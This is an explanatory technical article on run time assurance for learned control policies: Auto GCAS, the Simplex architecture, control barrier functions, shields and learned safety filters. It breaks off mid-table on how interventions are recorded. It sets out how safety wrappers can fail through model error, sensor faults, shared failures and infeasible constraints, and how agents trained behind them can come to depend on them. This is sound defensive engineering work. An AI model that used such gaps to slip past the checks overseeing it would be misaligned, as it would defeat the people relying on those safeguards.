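# Run time assurance for learned control policies, and the risk that agents come to depend on it

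## What run time assurance is and how an agent can come to depend on it

Run time assurance (RTA) is a method for keeping a machine safe when nobody can prove that its controller will always act safely. A layer of software between the controller and the machine checks each command while the system runs and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. The controller may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. Engineers have reinvented this layer many times, under names such as safety filter, shield and sandbox. "The wrapper" is a convenient short name, since the layer goes around the controller and does not depend on how the controller works.

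*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight over the Arizona desert in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warning in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". The student's instructor, watching from his own aircraft, ordered him over the radio three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

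The student, whose call sign is Ocho, came round to the sound of the radio and began to pull up himself, but the system had already started the manoeuvre. Thuloweit's Air Force account, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, explains that Auto GCAS continuously predicts the flight path and compares it with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. As soon as the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until the ground is clear. The system was new at the time. Thuloweit dates the start of installation to 2013, while Hobbs and colleagues date it to the autumn of 2014. By that August it had saved four pilots. Other air forces are still adding it. The Taipei Times reported in *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) that Taiwan planned to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028.

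The roles in that dive recur throughout the field. The pilot was the primary controller, which does the job but whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. The monitor compared the flight path with the terrain. The backup controller performed the roll and pull, a simple manoeuvre that engineers had verified in advance. The proposed action is what the primary controller commands, the executed action is what the machine does, and an intervention is a time step at which the two differ. Hobbs and colleagues give the wrapper two aims: keep the machine within its safety constraints and, as far as that allows, keep the executed action close to the proposed one. Auto GCAS does this by taking over completely for a few seconds, while other wrappers only adjust the command.

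Auto GCAS intervenes very late by design. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that took control unnecessarily. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still clear the ground. They did not consider an intervention inside that limit a nuisance, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The system is therefore meant for lapses like Ocho's, when a pilot who knows how to avoid the ground is unable to do so for some seconds.

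### From the Simplex architecture to learned controllers

The modern form of run time assurance owes a good deal to factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven improvement in yield and quality because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped the whole process. The standard protection then was to run copies of the software on several computers and use the majority's output. That protects against a broken computer but makes upgrades nearly impossible. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones. If they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system uses the faulty output.

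Their answer, the Simplex architecture, dropped the requirement that redundant controllers agree. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within its requirements. The new, unproven controller runs the plant while a trusted safety controller stands ready to take over, and a monitor watches the state of the plant but ignores what happens inside the new code. They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer keeps balanced on end, and invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it was running and to plant any bugs they liked. These changes could improve control but could not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same design to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

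Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. If it finishes within a time limit and the list is in order, which takes a single pass to check, they use that list. Otherwise the slow program sorts the items. The result is correct whatever the fast program does.

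Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to check that a steering command is correct. The monitor therefore checks only whether the command would leave the machine in a state that the simple controller can still stabilise, and rejects the command if it would not. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated normal controller should fly within the stability envelope of a second controller based on the control laws of the 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years.

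Neural network controllers suit this scheme because they can perform very well but are hard to prove safe. Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so flight testing cannot directly establish that rate. In 2021, Hobbs and colleagues acknowledged efforts to prove networks safe mathematically but judged that the networks' complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees. Verifying a wrapper instead avoids this problem, because the work gets no harder as the network grows and engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the network.

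The US Air Force already flies learned controllers with protection of this kind. Edwards Air Force Base describes machine-learning agents flying the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, at distances down to 2,000 feet and speeds of 1,200 miles per hour. According to the trade publication The Air Current, the aircraft kept its 1990s system of "safety trips", which monitors more than 200 limits. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to fly 27 intercepts against a T-38 over eight flights. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes a parallel programme in which engineers put an outside supplier's agent aboard and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their operators set.

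### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

Engineers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, improves by trying things and collecting rewards. The inverted pendulum is again an example, here as simulated in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). The state is the pendulum's angle and how fast it is turning, and the action is the torque the motor applies. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, and in this simulation it is a small neural network.

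Each time step lasts a twentieth of a second. The policy proposes a torque, the simulator works out the new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Hamilton and colleagues set the reward at 5 − (θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²), where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω the angular velocity and u the torque. An upright, motionless pendulum with an idle motor therefore earns the full 5. An episode, which is one attempt from start to finish, lasts 200 time steps but ends at once if the pendulum leans more than one radian, so an agent can earn at most 1,000 in total. Without the constant 5, extra steps could only lower the agent's total, and it might learn to drop the pendulum as fast as it could to end the episode.

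At first the actions are more or less random. The learning algorithm records each action and the reward that followed, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher total reward. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a given state. After enough falls, a pendulum leaning hard to one side gets a low value, so the algorithm can discourage the torques that led there without waiting for the pendulum to fall.

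Algorithms differ in whose actions they can learn from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy, meaning it learns from actions that the current policy has just selected and discards them after the update. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method, stores past experience and can learn from actions that an earlier version of the policy or another controller selected. This difference matters for run time assurance because a wrapper is another controller that selects the action in the agent's place whenever it intervenes.

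Learning this way takes many attempts. Hamilton and colleagues ran PPO on the pendulum, about the simplest task in the field, for 400,000 time steps (100 rounds of 4,000). In a simulator this only uses computer time, but a factory robot arm learning to place objects the same way could damage itself or the equipment around it, or injure a nearby worker. Developers usually respond by training in simulation and then moving the finished policy to the real machine, where it may perform badly because the simulator never quite matches reality. Another remedy is to subtract reward for unsafe behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such penalties are difficult to weight properly and do not guarantee safety in operation. An agent also has to break the rule to discover the penalty.

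A wrapper removes the danger from the first step by replacing any command that would make the arm hit someone, however clumsy the untrained policy is. The same wrapper makes up for the lack of proof once the machine is in service, so it is convenient to leave it on from the start of training to the end of operation.

### The safety of the pair and the safety of the policy

An agent that trains and works behind a wrapper can build up a spotless record, but that record reflects the combined behavior of the agent and the wrapper. The Simplex demonstration, for example, did not show that the audience's buggy code was good control software. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the whole is as safe as the first and can do what the second can. This does not require the second algorithm to be safe.

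A wrapper that meets its specification keeps the machine safe whatever the primary controller proposes, so an absence of accidents is no evidence of whether that controller is good or bad. A log of the wrapper's interventions is more informative, though a cautious wrapper also blocks some actions that would have done no harm.

An agent depends on its wrapper if it is safe and successful with the wrapper on but not with it off. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to study this dependence and found that it develops in some agents but not others.

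The F-16 example is misleading here because Ocho had learned to fly before he needed rescuing, and Auto GCAS stays out of the way of a pilot who is paying attention. An agent that trains behind a wrapper from the start is in nearly the opposite position, because the wrapper intervenes most when the agent has learned least. If the wrapper catches the pendulum every time, no episode ends in a fall, and an unsafe torque may earn as much reward as a safe one.

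The wrapper and the agent can fail in different ways. The wrapper fails when it does not prevent something it should have prevented. This can happen when its monitor misses a danger, a sensor gives it bad data, or the real machine behaves differently from the mathematical model behind the guarantee. The wrapper can also be inactive by design. Auto GCAS, for example, does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. The agent fails when its policy proposes unsafe actions, which can go on for years without consequence while the wrapper replaces them.

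An accident generally requires the agent to do something unsafe while the wrapper is out of action, so a rough estimate of the risk is the chance that the wrapper is out of action multiplied by the chance that the agent does something unsafe during that time. Suppose, for illustration, that the wrapper drops out for one hour in every 10,000. An agent that would cause an accident in one unprotected hour out of 1,000 then has an accident about once in ten million hours. A thoroughly dependent agent, which would cause one in nearly every unprotected hour, has an accident about once in 10,000 hours. Both agents have the same accident-free record until the first unprotected hour. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run time assurance is meant to add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace it, and in this example the agent that doesn't merit that confidence has about a thousand times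 as many accidents.

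## Building the wrapper: safe set, monitor and override

A wrapper can only enforce safety rules that engineers have written down, so they start by defining the states the machine must never enter. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 m apart. Engineers write each rule as a function of the machine's state whose value is zero or positive when the machine obeys the rule. The states that obey every rule form the constraint set.

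A vehicle driving straight at a wall illustrates the whole design with a single rule, that its distance from the wall must not drop below zero. Suppose the vehicle is 10 m from the wall, approaching at 4 m/s, and can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². Its controller sets the acceleration once a second and holds it constant in between. The policy now outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the maximum.

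### From forbidden states to the safe set

The simplest wrapper would predict where the vehicle will be one second later and reject any action that puts it in the wall. During that second the vehicle covers 4 m at its present speed plus 1 m from the acceleration, which leaves it 5 m from the wall, so the wrapper allows the action. But the vehicle is now moving at 6 m/s, and stopping from a speed v at 2 m/s² takes v²/4 metres, or 9 m. Even with the brakes fully on, it covers the remaining 5 m in the next second and hits the wall at 4 m/s.

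A longer prediction does not necessarily fix this. Many designs simulate the untrusted controller a few seconds ahead and let it continue if the simulation stays safe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with counterexamples that this method can fail, because inertia and delays may mean the backup controller takes over too late to keep the system safe. Suppose the vehicle starts 13 m from the wall at 4 m/s and the wrapper simulates two seconds ahead. The vehicle covers 12 m while accelerating in the simulation, so the wrapper lets the controller continue. One second later the vehicle is 8 m from the wall and needs 9 m to stop.

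The wrapper has to check whether the machine can still be saved, and this is the purpose of the safe set: a set of states from each of which some available action keeps the machine inside the set. Control engineers also call it a control invariant set. For the vehicle it consists of the states in which the distance to the wall, d, is at least the stopping distance. The function

h = d − v²/4

is therefore zero or positive exactly on the safe set, and it has a plain meaning, the distance the vehicle would have to spare if it braked fully from now on. (If the vehicle is moving away from the wall, h is just d.) At the start h is 10 − 4 = 6 m. After the proposed action it would be 5 − 9 = −4 m. The vehicle would then be in a state that breaks no rule yet but leads to a collision whatever anyone does.

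School mechanics is enough to find the safe set for a vehicle and a wall, but for most machines finding it is the hardest part of the job. Hobbs and colleagues list several methods, including automatic searches that work when the equations of motion are polynomials, and numerical solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi equations, which describe the states from which a machine can avoid a forbidden region. The computation required by the Hamilton-Jacobi method grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*), so engineers often settle for a smaller safe set that they can compute.

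### The monitor

The monitor checks whether the proposed action would keep the machine inside the safe set. An explicit monitor uses a formula to predict the state one step ahead, computes h for that state, and approves the action if h is zero or more. For the vehicle, h is −4 m, so the monitor rejects the acceleration. Nearly all the work is done in advance, so the check on board takes very little computation.

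An implicit monitor uses simulation instead of the formula. It predicts the state one step ahead and simulates the backup controller from there. It approves the action if the simulated path avoids every forbidden state and ends in a backup set, a small set of states that engineers know to be safe indefinitely. The backup set can be standing still for a ground vehicle, circling in clear airspace for an airliner, or coasting in an orbit clear of its neighbours for a spacecraft. In the example, the simulated braking starts 5 m from the wall at 6 m/s and ends in a collision, so this monitor also rejects the proposal. Auto GCAS uses an implicit monitor.

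Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between computing an explicit safe set beforehand and simulating a backup manoeuvre on board. Explicit safe sets quickly become intractable for complicated machines, while simulating a single manoeuvre takes little computation. If the surroundings change, engineers only need to update the simulation. But prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre, and the computer checks the simulated path only at separate instants, so it could miss a violation between them. Designs can combine the methods by computing a larger backup set beforehand, which shortens the simulation.

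An implicit design also doesn't require a proof that the backup controller always finds a safe path, because the monitor checks every path it offers. If the backup controller fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check until it reaches the backup set. The backup controller can therefore even be a neural network.

### The override

When the monitor rejects an action, the wrapper must supply another. Simplex switching executes the backup controller's command, which for the vehicle is full braking at 2 m/s². A second later the vehicle is 7 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s. It needs 1 m to stop, so it still has 6 m to spare. Full braking leaves h unchanged because the stopping distance shrinks by the distance the vehicle covers.

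A minimal-change filter executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. If the vehicle accelerates at a for one second, it ends up 6 − a/2 metres from the wall at a speed of 4 + a. To stay in the safe set it needs

6 − a/2 ≥ (4 + a)²/4.

Multiplying by four and collecting terms gives a² + 10a − 8 ≤ 0, so a can be at most √33 − 5, or about 0.74 m/s². The filter applies this acceleration instead of the proposed 2 m/s². The vehicle moves towards the wall throughout the second, so it is closest at the end and checking that moment is enough.

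| Action during the next second | Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Needed to stop (m) | To spare (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, no wrapper | +2.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 | −4.00 |
| Simplex switching | −2.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Minimal-change filter | +0.74 | 5.63 | 4.74 | 5.63 | 0.00 |
| Minimal-change filter that keeps half the margin | −0.42 | 6.21 | 3.58 | 3.21 | 3.00 |

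Suppose the policy keeps proposing 2 m/s² every second. Under simplex switching, the vehicle first brakes. When it is 7 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, another second of acceleration would leave it 4 m from the wall and needing exactly 4 m to stop. The monitor therefore approves the acceleration. In total, the vehicle brakes for one second, accelerates for one, and brakes for two more before it stops. Hobbs and colleagues call this switching back and forth "chatter" and note that it can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the backup controller in charge until a release condition is met, as in Auto GCAS.

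Under the minimal-change filter, the vehicle accelerates gently for one second and then must brake fully until it stops. Both vehicles stop right at the wall, so a real design would place the boundary short of it. The two overrides also give a learning agent very different experience, since simplex switching replaces its action entirely and the filter only adjusts it.

### The mathematics of the minimal-change filter

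The filter in the table's third row uses up the whole 6 m margin in one second. Engineers usually want a gentler approach, and a control barrier function (CBF) provides it. This is a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set and for which some available action always satisfies a limit on how fast h may fall. In the step-by-step form that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use, the condition is

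h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state), with ρ between 0 and 1.

ρ is the share of the margin that must remain after each step. After k steps at least ρᵏ of the original margin is left, so h never becomes negative. With ρ = 0 the vehicle may accelerate at 0.74 m/s². With ρ = 0.5 it must keep 3 m of its 6 m margin, and the same algebra gives a² + 10a + 4 ≤ 0, so it must brake at 0.42 m/s² or more. Over the following two seconds it brakes at about 1.0 and then 1.2 m/s². With ρ = 1 it may not lose any margin and must brake at 2 m/s², which is the simplex command.

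The continuous-time form assumes that the equations of motion are dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the action. The rate at which h changes is then ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, where ∇h is the gradient of h, the direction in which it grows fastest. The condition becomes

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a constant times h. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. The condition is linear in u even when the safe set has a complicated shape. Finding the permitted action closest to the proposal is therefore a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Hobbs and colleagues call the result an active set invariance filter (ASIF). An implicit version imposes similar constraints at points all along the simulated backup path.

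With one constraint and no limit on the action, nobody needs to run an optimiser. Take a robot whose command is its velocity, and write p for the proposed velocity, n for ∇h and b for −αh, with α now a constant. The condition is n·p ≥ b. If p satisfies it, the robot executes p. Otherwise it executes

p + (b − n·p) n/‖n‖²,

which adds just enough velocity in the direction of n to meet the condition exactly. Suppose the robot is 2 m from a wall, α is 0.5 per second, and the policy proposes 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. Here b is −1 and n·p is −3, so the proposal falls short by 2. The filter cuts the approach speed from 3 to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone. Yang and colleagues use this formula to filter actions in 4,096 simulated environments at once, where solving an optimisation problem at every step would slow training down.

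The rate of change of h has to depend directly on the action. Distance to the wall would not work as a CBF for the vehicle, because its rate of change depends only on the speed, which an acceleration does not change instantly. The term containing u vanishes, and the condition no longer restricts the action. The spare distance d − v²/4 works because it includes the speed.

The continuous-time condition also assumes that the controller can react at every instant. For the vehicle, h changes at a rate of −4 − 2a, so with α(h) = h the condition permits an acceleration of up to 1 m/s². If the controller holds that for a full second, the vehicle ends up 5.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s and needs 6.25 m to stop. It has left the safe set, even though the controller met the condition when it chose the acceleration. With ten decisions a second, the same error would be less than a centimetre per step. For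 robots with velocity commands, Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps of length Δt, h is at least (1 − αΔt)ᵏ times its starting value, minus a term that shrinks to zero with Δt. They consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less small enough to use the continuous formula.

### Shields for finite models

Computer scientists arrived at much the same design through formal verification, the practice of proving properties of programs and circuits. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a wrapper, which they call a shield, for a model with finitely many states. One example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

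Their algorithm turns this into a two-player game. The environment picks any water level that the inflow and outflow limits allow, and the controller picks the valve position. The algorithm then finds the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid breaking a rule whatever the environment does. This region is the safe set of the finite model, which has 602 states for the tank. The shield blocks every action that could lead out of the safe set. For example, it won't let the valve open above 93 litres, since three seconds at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 99.

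A finite shield has several advantages over a filter for a continuous system. It can be computed automatically, and its rules can cover sequences of events, such as how long a valve stays open. The proof also shows that the shield blocks no more than safety requires under its model, because any action it blocks could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. A minimal-change filter makes the smallest correction at the current step, which does not guarantee the least interference over the whole sequence.

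The finite model has no natural measure of how close two actions are, because a valve is either open or closed. When the agent picks an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a fixed safe action or, if the agent supplies a ranked list, the next safe action on it. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the agent instead receives the list of safe actions before it chooses, so there is nothing to override.

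The drawback is that the method scales poorly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) extends it to models with chance events, where there may be no completely safe action. The shield rates each action by how it affects the probability of staying safe, and blocks any action that is worse than the best one by more than a threshold δ allows. Large applications are still hard to compute. Remedies include looking only a limited number of steps ahead and building a separate shield for each adversary.

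Applying the method to a vehicle requires dividing its continuous range of positions and speeds into cells and working out which cells lead to which. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) does this and then solves the game on the cells. No algorithm can work out the transitions rigorously in general, so the method approximates them. The proof therefore holds for the grid of cells, and whether it also holds for the vehicle depends on the approximation. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) makes the same criticism of earlier shields built on models estimated from data.

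### What the guarantee rests on

Every proof described so far holds only for a model of the system. This is unusually explicit in the water tank shield. If the tank ever does something the model rules out, such as filling at 3 litres per second, the algorithm counts the game as won, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. Filters for continuous systems have the same limitation, though it's less obvious.

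After the filter has let the vehicle accelerate at 0.74 m/s², the vehicle is 5.63 m from the wall and moving at 4.74 m/s. That is just enough room to stop if the brakes deliver 2 m/s². On a wet road where they deliver only 1.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 7.5 m and hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s. Engineers can allow for this by requiring the CBF condition to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. Hobbs and colleagues show that if the bounds form a shape with flat sides, checking the corners is enough.

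Another way is to subtract a margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the condition h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state), where c is the margin and 1 − γ corresponds to ρ. With c = 1 m and γ = 1, the vehicle may accelerate at only 0.39 m/s². That would still be too much on the wet road, where the vehicle would have 5.8 m left and need 6.4 m. A margin helps only if it is at least as large as the error it must absorb, and a designer can learn the size of that error only from steps the machine has already taken.

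The wrapper also needs an accurate estimate of the machine's position. If the vehicle's sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by one metre, the filter brakes too late and the vehicle hits the wall at 2 m/s. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) points out that the standard CBF guarantee assumes complete knowledge of the state as well as a correct model. With incomplete sensor data, the filter needs a version of the guarantee that tolerates measurement errors, and the paper proves a limit on what any such version can achieve. The usual approach is to plan for the worst state consistent with the measurements. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies this approach for small drones that have to keep apart while satellite positioning is poor. It compares using the worst case to correct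 the policy's actions with using it to alter the policy's observations.

A wrapper that shares its sensors with the policy can fail with it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a filter reading the same corrupted camera stream or map as the planner may repeat the planner's mistake. (The survey uses "runtime assurance" only for switching to a backup, while Hobbs and colleagues use it more broadly.) Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), adds that a shared failure of memory, power or scheduling can disable the policy and its safeguards at once. Among other things, the designers of Auto GCAS had to rule out one such failure, in which a navigation system fault made the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground.

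Actuator limits enter through the choice of h. Suppose the engineers had assumed the vehicle could brake at 4 m/s², twice its real limit. The filter would approve the original proposal of 2 m/s². One second later, 5 m from the wall at 6 m/s, it would require braking of at least 3.5 m/s², and no action the vehicle could take would satisfy the condition. The closed-form formula can fail in the same way because it assumes that the robot can reach any velocity.

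In such a case the quadratic program has no solution, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready. Conflicting rules can also leave the program without a solution. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a boundary it must stay within, at the same time. One modular design would deal with the ground first and might let the aircraft cross the fence.

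Yin and colleagues found the problem in simulations of a pole balanced on a moving cart. They tested a predictive safety filter, a minimal-change filter that plans several steps ahead and requires the plan to end in a safe set. The filter used a simplified linear model of the cart, while the simulation used the full nonlinear equations. When the noise in the proposed actions was strongest, the solver found no solution and the filter stopped working. With somewhat less noise, in a task where the cart had to follow a moving target, the system broke its limits on 68 per cent of time steps with the filter and 23 per cent without it. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the filter's limited horizon, which let short-term corrections push the cart into states it could not recover from.

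### The price of a cautious safe set

Engineers who doubt the model will naturally shrink the safe set, but this reduces the machine's performance. Suppose the vehicle's engineers are unsure of the brakes and assume a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s² when the true value is 2 m/s². At 10 m and 4 m/s, the filter now makes the vehicle brake at 0.47 m/s², although it could safely accelerate at 0.74 m/s². At 10 m and 4.5 m/s, the vehicle would count as outside the safe set, because its calculated stopping distance would be 10.1 m when the true distance is 5.1 m.

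The choice of backup controller can have a similar effect. Miller and colleagues recommend switching to the backup when the machine is about to leave the recoverable set, the states from which the backup is sure to preserve safety. They show that this is safe but can rule out safe uses of the untrusted controller. For example, if a vehicle could steer around the wall but its backup controller can only brake, the backup would intervene long before the steering policy was in difficulty.

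Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing wrappers by how often they intervene, how much they change the action, and the size of their safe sets. A fixed setting such as ρ or α may suit one controller and hamper another. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, report that filters with hand-tuned, fixed parameters are often too conservative because they do not adapt to the controller. They train the controller and the filter's parameters together, starting from a valid CBF that somebody must still supply. In simulation, this method reliably satisfied the constraints without solving a quadratic program at run time.

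### Wrappers that are themselves learned

There may be no reliable equations or known safe set for a walking robot with dozens of moving parts, so researchers have begun to learn the wrapper as well as the policy. This weakens the case for having a wrapper, because a learned one is also hard to verify. The strength of the remaining guarantee depends on the design, and *Towards Safe World Models* argues that systems with formal, robust and purely empirical guarantees should not all be called "safe" without qualification.

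Yin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to set the coefficients of a quadratic program that acts as the filter. Training rewards the filter for leaving actions alone and penalizes it when the system breaks a limit or when the filter changes an action too much. In the pole-balancing task with the noisiest controller, the system broke its limits on 85 per cent of time steps without a filter, 10 per cent with an ordinary neural network as the filter, and none with the learned quadratic program. The learned program also needed about one thirty-sixth as much arithmetic per step as the predictive filter.

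The filter's structure lets Yin and colleagues set up an optimisation problem that searches for the worst violation the filter could permit from any state in a given set. If there is none, the filter is certified to keep the system in the set for any proposed action. The certificate holds only for linear dynamics. The cart and pole are nonlinear, so the zero in that experiment was measured over 100 episodes, not proved. The certificate also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, though the filter can perform well after about ten iterations. The method learns without a model, but checking the certificate requires the matrices that describe how the system moves.

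Dyna-SAuR, introduced in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), needs even less to start with, only a definition of failure and some initial data. It trains a group of neural networks to predict how the machine moves and treats their disagreement as a sign that the prediction is unreliable. The filter learns entirely inside this model. It receives one point for every step that stays safe and within the region where the networks agree, and a large penalty for leaving. The agent then explores with the filter in place, the new data improve the model, and the next filter can be less restrictive.

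Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart and pole that had to reach a goal and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the other methods they tried. On the cart and pole it had at most one failure in each of ten runs. A wrapper with a valid proof would have none under the conditions the proof assumes. They define safety as avoiding failure with high probability over a limited time, and say that it carries over to the real machine only as far as the learned model is accurate. Their filter is therefore better suited to training in which a rare failure is acceptable than to a passenger aircraft.

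A stricter approach is to learn the safe set and then formally verify it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a neural network to serve as h and verifies that a fixed backup policy keeps the system inside the set the network describes. This is much closer to the classical guarantee, but the verification applies to a second neural network that approximates how the machine moves under the backup policy. The paper suggests that an extra margin could absorb the approximation error. The method also requires known equations of motion, which it uses to check the proposed action.

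Without such a proof, a learned certificate has no guarantee, because neural networks only approximate the function they are trained to represent. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes checks engineers can still make after training. They can run the machine with the filter on from many sampled states and use the results to bound the probability of a violation. This treats the learned filter as a black box, so it works for large networks, but the bound is statistical. They can also try to compute every state the machine could reach, which gives a firmer answer. However, it is difficult to follow a whole set of states through the network's nonlinear layers, and with a learned wrapper the effort again grows with the size of the network.

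## Training with the wrapper: what the agent is told when it is overridden

A wrapper works with any policy, so engineers can train the policy without it and add it afterwards, but the policy then can't learn to adapt to the wrapper's corrections. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated drones without a safety filter to fly a figure of eight. These drones scored an average of 222 out of 250 without the filter, but only 200 with it. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because the filter's limits cut off the edges of the figure. But drones trained with the filter scored 214 under the same limits and flew more smoothly.

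In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap with a learned filter. In a simulated driving task, policies trained with the filter earned 19.2 on average, while policies trained without it earned 9.0, even though the same kind of filter corrected their actions in the final test.

### The filtered environment

When training with the wrapper, the agent observes the state s and proposes an action a. The wrapper outputs the executed action φ(s,a), which is a if the monitor approves a. The simulator applies φ(s,a) and returns the next state s′ and the reward r(s, φ(s,a)). The agent only proposes actions and observes the results, so for learning purposes the wrapper and the machine are one environment, called the filtered environment.

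For the vehicle from the previous section, 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, a proposal of 2 m/s² makes a crash unavoidable without a wrapper but leaves just enough room to stop with the minimal-change filter.

The filtered environment is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard algorithms can run on it unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues proved for finite models that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges behind a shield. The shield must choose replacements by a rule that stays fixed during training, and the agent must observe everything the shield's decision depends on. In the water tank, for example, the shield lets the valve close only after it has been open for three seconds. An agent that sees the water level but not how long the valve has been open would find that the same proposal at the same level is sometimes accepted and sometimes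 overridden.

A learned wrapper can break the first condition because it may change while the agent is learning. Zhang and colleagues hold their filter fixed during each update of the policy. They got a similar result (18.5 against 19.2) when they trained new policies behind a finished filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on robots that play a touchdown game against each other, also states that the filter must be the same in training and in service. It reports that policies trained this way learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

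Training in the filtered environment need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that the best return there equals the best return of any safe policy in the original environment, provided the filter is perfect. A perfect filter keeps the machine in the largest possible safe set and changes only actions that would take it outside that set. The result holds because a policy that is already safe passes through such a filter unchanged, so it gets the same return with or without the filter. Conversely, whatever an agent proposes, the executed actions are safe, so a safe policy that chose those actions itself would get the same return.

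The filter that must keep half of the vehicle's margin is not perfect in this sense. It makes the vehicle brake when it could safely accelerate, and training cannot recover the lost time. Also, only executed actions matter in the theorem, so a policy that proposes 2 m/s² and one that proposes 0.74 m/s² are equally good if the filter executes 0.74 m/s² for both.

### Three ways to record an intervention

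Learning algorithms work from records of the form (s, a, r, s′), which hold the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the wrapper overrides the agent, the engineer has to choose whether to record the action the agent proposed or the one the wrapper substituted.

Suppose the vehicle earns one point for each metre it covers towards the wall, and the agent proposes 2 m/s². The minimal-change filter executes 0.74 m/s², and the vehicle covers 4.37 m. Simplex switching applies full braking, and the vehicle covers 3 m. The possible records are listed below, with an example penalty of one point.

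| What the engineer records | Tuple | With the minimal-change filter | With simplex switching |
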